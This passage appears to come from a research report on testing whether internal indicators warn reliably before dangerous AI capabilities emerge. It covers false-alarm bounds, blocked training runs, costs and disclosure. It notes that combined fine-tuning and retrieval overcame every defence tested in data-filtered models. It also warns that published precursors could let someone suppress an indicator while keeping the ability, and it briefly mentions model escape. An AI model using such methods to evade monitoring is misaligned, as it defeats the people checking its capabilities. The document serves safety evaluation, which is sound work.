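### What a clean record is worth

If an indicator's true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarm in n blocked runs is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

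f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Howe's two-signal rule for induction raised no alarms in the 33 blocked runs, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.7% on its false-alarm rate in such runs. Lowering the bound to 5% would require 59 runs without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% would require 299.

Even the 8.7% bound is optimistic, because the 33 runs were not equally hard tests. Only ten used the harder language, in which previous-token heads form for an unrelated reason, and those ten runs are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 26%. If components of dangerous skills usually also have harmless uses, 26% is the more relevant bound.

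The table shows what an alarm, or the lack of one, would mean if 5% of runs cross the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of crossings that the indicator detects.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Chance of a crossing after an alarm | Chance of a crossing after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 26% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 23% | 2.8% |

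Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more informative, but it hardly changes the risk of a crossing when there is no alarm. That risk depends on sensitivity, the share of crossings the indicator detects. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% when the indicator is used on a new kind of model, the risk when there is no alarm rises almost fivefold. Blocked runs can't be used to measure this fall because they contain no crossings.

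### Repeated runs with the rule fixed in advance

The natural first step is to repeat Howe's main experiment on much larger models. Researchers would train about thirty models with 7 billion weights each on ordinary text, changing only the random seed, and save frequent checkpoints around when they expect the ability to appear. Before training, they would deposit the whole rule with a third party, including the measurement, the alarm level and the forecast interval.

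An indicator should be tested on an ability whose timing varies between seeds. In Howe's toy networks, the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest to develop induction, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance, so the other runs were already a fair guide to the timing. Other abilities vary more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned to give the right answer, and the others learned at widely different points in training. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million weights and at 410 million. Runs that fail by chance are also useful for checking whether an indicator gives false alarms, because nobody has altered their training, although some might have succeeded with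 more training.

Dong (2026) ran the closest existing test on larger models in *The Kinetics of Training*. Dong fitted a timing rule to five Pythia models, froze its constants and used a precursor to predict when an ability would appear in six other models. The median error was 5%. When Dong replaced the precursor with randomly chosen attention heads, 200 in all, the error was 42.5%, no better than guessing. Any study of an indicator should include a control like this.

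The 5% figure is less reliable than it looks. Dong estimated arrival times by interpolating between public checkpoints, which accounts for some of the apparent precision. Other reasonable thresholds and interpolation methods gave median errors from 4.4% to 13.0%. Dong is also an independent researcher who worked alone, and the models had at most 1.4 billion weights.

Researchers also need a definition of "crossing" that noise can't easily trigger. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, varying either the starting weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between those models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run, so researchers can estimate the noise without training extra models. Suppose a model's true score stays one standard deviation below the threshold for 30 checkpoints, and the noise is independent at each one.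 The measured score will almost certainly exceed the threshold at least once. It has about a 48% chance of doing so twice in a row, and about a 9% chance of three times. Howe required two consecutive passes, which worked for a clean measurement of induction but may be too few for a noisy benchmark.

If all thirty models gain the ability and the alarm comes first every time, the true miss rate is probably below 10%. With one miss, it is probably below 15%. The indicator fails if it misses more than one crossing, if its alarms come too late for the developer's planned response, or if it predicts the timing no better than the average of the other runs.

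### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Researchers have already built blocked runs at this scale by filtering information about biological hazards out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, with no loss of unrelated abilities. Barez and colleagues describe a later method that filters individual tokens instead of documents. It does less damage to other abilities and became more effective as models grew.

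Filtering the training data changes more than the target ability, though. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that deleting some personal information can make a model memorise more of what remains. An indicator might therefore fail to trigger in filtered runs because of a side effect of the filtering. Similarly, one of Howe's grokking probes mostly detected the change to training.

The remedy is to block the ability in several ways that have different side effects. Dong's experiments suggest two. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text and found that the ability formed only above a minimum share of these passages. The ability appeared in all 10 runs above that share and in none of the 12 below it. Runs just above and just below the minimum would have nearly identical data, so an alarm that distinguished them would have to detect something close to the ability itself. Dong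 also found that a network trained for too long without the passages could no longer learn the ability once they were added, even though its overall loss kept falling. An alarm that merely responds to the data would go off for such a network, even though the ability never forms.

In some blocked runs, the precursor should also be useful for something else, as it was in Howe's harder language. At larger scale, researchers could include plenty of text where the precursor helps but none where the full skill does.

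*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) shows why this kind of control matters. It tracks how many independent directions a model's internal representations use on a task. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, this number collapsed and recovered within the first 1,000 steps, about 49,000 steps before the model could do logical deduction. Tasks also ranked in almost the same order on this measure at 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. But the collapse happened on all seven standard benchmarks at every size. An alarm based on the collapse alone would probably go off in every run, and its long lead time would reflect only how late the ability arrived.

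Reaching 299 clean runs is easier if each run tests several abilities. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *Hubble* to study memorisation in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They inserted many short texts into the training data and chose at random how often each one appeared, from never to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and general performance did not suffer. Researchers could likewise insert material for a random half of twenty invented skills in each run. Thirty runs would then contain 300 cases in which a skill was blocked.

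Those 300 cases would provide less evidence than 300 separate runs, because every ten cases share a network and anything odd about that network could affect all ten. Wei and colleagues also trained three extra models to check that their insertions did not interfere with one another, and a study of skills would need the same check.

Researchers should report results for each kind of blocked run separately, because an average would have hidden the failure of Howe's original rule in the harder language. A reasonable standard is to require evidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% for every kind. If the alarm regularly fires in even one kind, that is enough reason to reject the indicator, or at least to add another signal, as Howe did.

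### Changed data, optimisers and architectures

Thirty runs with different seeds test only one training recipe. The formula for false alarms also applies to recipes. Howe's rules passed three blind tests on new settings, which leaves up to a 63% chance of failure on a fourth. If a rule worked for all eight combinations of two datasets, two optimisers and two architectures, the bound would still be 31%. Lowering it to 10% would take 29 recipes without a failure.

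These figures assume that the next recipe comes from the same distribution as the ones already tested. If a frontier developer invents a new training method, it may fall outside that distribution, and then no number of familiar recipes would give a reliable bound.

Researchers could begin with existing models, such as the collection Heineman and colleagues used, which were trained on 25 text datasets at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion weights. If a rule worked on all 25, its chance of failing on another dataset of the same general kind would be at most 11%. This would not show whether the rule holds for new optimisers or architectures. The test would also work only if the saved checkpoints were close enough together to show which change came first.

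Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely separated model sizes to be more informative than many similar ones. When they compared architectures, they fitted each scaling law on two sizes and checked it on a third. An indicator study could do the same with models of, say, 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but it would also have to tune each recipe properly at every size.

An indicator can still be useful if its alarm level changes between training recipes, as long as researchers can calculate the new level from small models trained with the new recipe. A developer could then set the alarm level before a large run. The indicator fails if researchers can find the right level only after seeing when the ability appeared in the large models.

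### Post-training and elicitation budgets

The studies so far concern base models. The comparison proposed earlier would test whether an indicator also works for finished systems, by comparing models above and below the alarm level under the same post-training and elicitation. Combining three post-training methods, two scaffolds and three budgets would give 18 conditions for each model.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models illustrate what these tests might find. The models resisted further training on the subject filtered out of their training data, but they answered questions on it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. An indicator that gave no warning for these models would be correct about what their weights contain but would miss what they could do with web access.

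Blocked runs therefore need rechecking whenever the elicitation method changes. When O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with relevant passages, they overcame every defence they tested, including some that had withstood either method alone. Researchers who tried the methods only separately would have reported that the ability was still blocked.

This kind of elicitation takes little compute compared with pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues' longest training attack used about 305 million tokens, while each original model was trained on 550 billion. Each attack took around 17 hours on two chips. Skilled staff would probably cost more than the compute, because they have to build good scaffolds and check that the models use them properly.

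The indicator fails if a model below the alarm level crosses the threshold under any condition the developer expects users to reach. A narrower claim may still hold. For example, researchers could state that the absence of an alarm is informative for systems without web access, and the developer would have to stop relying on the indicator as soon as someone gave the system web access.

### A harmless skill made of several parts

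Researchers should not train models to build weapons to validate an indicator, so they need to test it on a harmless skill with a similar structure, such as programming in an invented language. They could write a manual and a set of tasks that require a model to look up rules, write a program, test it, find the fault and plan a repair. No model could have learned the language elsewhere, and the researchers would control how much training material covered each part of the skill.

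Like its toy version, this study would need nine kinds of blocked run, one for each of eight skills and one for the ability to combine them. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 5% for each kind would take 59 clean runs per kind, or 531 in total. This is feasible with models of 1 billion weights if researchers make the tasks simple enough for models of that size.

Researchers would also need a way to find precursors without working out the entire mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues demonstrated one on Pythia. They took the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied its attention patterns into the checkpoint before it. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, which identified heads that the ability depended on. The method requires a model that already has the ability, so researchers would have to find the precursor in one set of runs and test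 it in another. For a hazard that no model has shown, they could only use harmless tasks they believed were similar.

The alarm fails if it regularly goes off in any of the nine kinds of blocked run. It also fails if multiplying the success rates on the separate steps gives a forecast that is just as early and accurate, because a developer would then have no reason to look inside the model.

### Testing more often

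A developer could spend the same resources on running its capability tests at more checkpoints. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight when a model is in use, a third of what it takes in training. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt would therefore take about 3 × 10^21 operations for a model with 300 billion weights. Fifty such tests would take 1.5 × 10^23, slightly less than training the thirty models in the study of repeated runs. This estimate leaves out the extra computation for very long texts, but its order of magnitude is right.

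More frequent tests would detect an ability soon after it appeared, whereas an indicator is supposed to give warning beforehand. In the earlier example, with an alarm on day 51 and the ability on day 60, tests every two days would detect the ability by day 62. The indicator's earlier warning is valuable if stronger security takes a week to set up. It is much less valuable if the developer can stop training on day 62 and wait until the security is ready, unless a theft or an escape could happen between days 60 and 62.

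Partial progress on a test can also give advance warning, as it did on AISI's simulated network. Barez and colleagues describe another way to extend tests, in which Jones and colleagues used the highest success rates in a small sample of queries to forecast rare harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

A fair comparison of an indicator with frequent testing would use the same compute and false alarm rate for both, and measure how much warning each provides. If frequent testing does as well, the developer should choose it, because a test result is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on a theory of the mechanism. An indicator is most likely to do better where a proper test is slow, as with Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial, which would be impractical to repeat at fifty checkpoints.

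### What the studies would cost

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^21 operations, at six operations per weight per token. Training thirty such models takes 1.8 × 10^23. The last column of the table is based on an assumed frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Study | Runs | Model size and training tokens | Operations | Share of one frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
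| Repeated runs with different seeds | 30 | 7 billion, 140 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.035% |
| Blocked runs for a 1% bound | 299 | 1 billion, 20 billion | 3.6 × 10^22 | 0.007% |
| Eight recipes with ten seeds each | 80 | 7 billion, 140 billion | 4.7 × 10^23 | 0.09% |
| Composite skill, nine kinds of block | 531 | 1 billion, 20 billion | 6.4 × 10^22 | 0.013% |

Together these come to about 0.15% of the assumed frontier run. If the frontier run used only 3 × 10^25 operations, the total would be about 2.5%, which a company that trains such models could still afford. The thirty repeated runs would take 1,000 chips about five days if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost around $300,000.

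The real total would be higher because researchers would also have to tune each recipe, store thousands of checkpoints and carry out elicitation. Some abilities also need longer training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until they scored 50% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, which took almost four times as much compute per model as the runs in the first row. This was still a modest ability, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

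These sums are small compared with what developers already spend on research. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. But $300,000 is a serious obstacle for a university group, so independent replication would probably need public funding or donated compute.

### How much evidence each use needs

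A developer doesn't need every study before it uses an indicator at all.

| Use | What the developer needs to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run an extra test after an alarm | Alarms pick out better moments than a random schedule would | A few repeated and blocked runs |
| Tighten security or pause training after an alarm | False alarms are rare with the current recipe | Also blocked runs in which the precursor forms for another reason, and changed recipes |
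| Skip a scheduled test after silence | The indicator rarely misses a crossing in the finished system | All the studies, with many more runs in which the ability forms |
| Reassure a regulator after silence | The same, without having to trust the developer | All the studies, repeated by an independent group, and the indicator's record on the developer's earlier models |

An extra test is easy to justify. If an indicator has 90% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 8.7%, about one in three extra tests prompted by it would find a model that had crossed the threshold or was about to, and the rest would find nothing.

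Skipping a test because the indicator gives no warning is much harder to justify. It makes sense only if the chance of a crossing, multiplied by the harm from missing it, is less than the cost of the test. At 90% sensitivity, the chance of a crossing after no warning is 0.6%, so the harm would have to be less than about 175 times the cost of the test. At 50% sensitivity, the limit falls to about 36 times. The cost of a test that uses 3 × 10^21 operations is trivial compared with the harm from a successful attack on a company's network, let alone from a biological weapon.

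If the harm is, conservatively, 1,000 times the cost, the chance of a crossing when the indicator gives no warning would have to be below 0.1%, which requires a miss rate below about 1.7%. Demonstrating that would take about 170 runs in which the ability formed and the indicator gave a warning every time. Those runs would establish the miss rate only for models like the ones tested, so the developer would still have to allow for the possibility that the indicator may miss more often in frontier models. For most computer-based tests, then, running the test is simpler than proving that it is unnecessary. The absence of a warning might reasonably help a developer decide which of several models to put first through a slow and expensive laboratory trial.

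### Missing hazards, changing recipes and published precursors

A model with 7 billion weights can't attack a defended network or guide a novice through virus production, so an indicator's success at that size is weak evidence that it would predict either ability. Studies of small models are therefore better for rejecting indicators than for approving them. If an indicator fails when researchers change the optimiser or give the model a browser, there is no reason to trust it for a more complicated skill in a larger model. An indicator that still works after such changes deserves a trial on frontier models, in which developers could record its readings on every run while continuing to test as usual. Evidence would accumulate slowly because models rarely cross a dangerous-capability threshold, but a few clear misses would be enough to end the trial.

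Training methods also change quickly, so an indicator could be out of date by the time researchers have validated it. A large developer could train thirty models in less than a week, so compute is not the main difficulty. The developer could follow Howe's advice on retesting by repeating a short version of the studies for each new training recipe. Repeating the post-training and elicitation tests would take longer, because those methods keep changing after a model is released. A sensible rule would be for approval to lapse whenever the recipe changes. Until someone had rechecked the indicator, it could be used only to prompt extra tests. If it needed complete revalidation every few months, frequent testing would probably be a better use of resources.

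Publishing precursors could also help people build the abilities that the precursors are meant to warn about. When Baherwani and colleagues biased a small network's attention towards the correct pattern, the network learned an artificial task almost immediately instead of after long plateaus. A published precursor of a dangerous skill might offer a similar shortcut. It could also show a careless developer how to keep the indicator low without removing the ability.

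Most of the work can be public, because the methods, the invented skills and the results on harmless tasks reveal little about weapons. Researchers could share precursors of hazardous skills only with developers, government institutes and auditors. They could still make a prospective test verifiable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the rule, a short code that commits them to the exact text without revealing it, and disclosing the rule to auditors after the runs had finished. Fewer people could look for mistakes under this arrangement, which may be acceptable for an indicator that only prompts extra tests. But a developer that wants to use a secret indicator to justify skipping tests would be asking the public to accept a claim that few outsiders could check.
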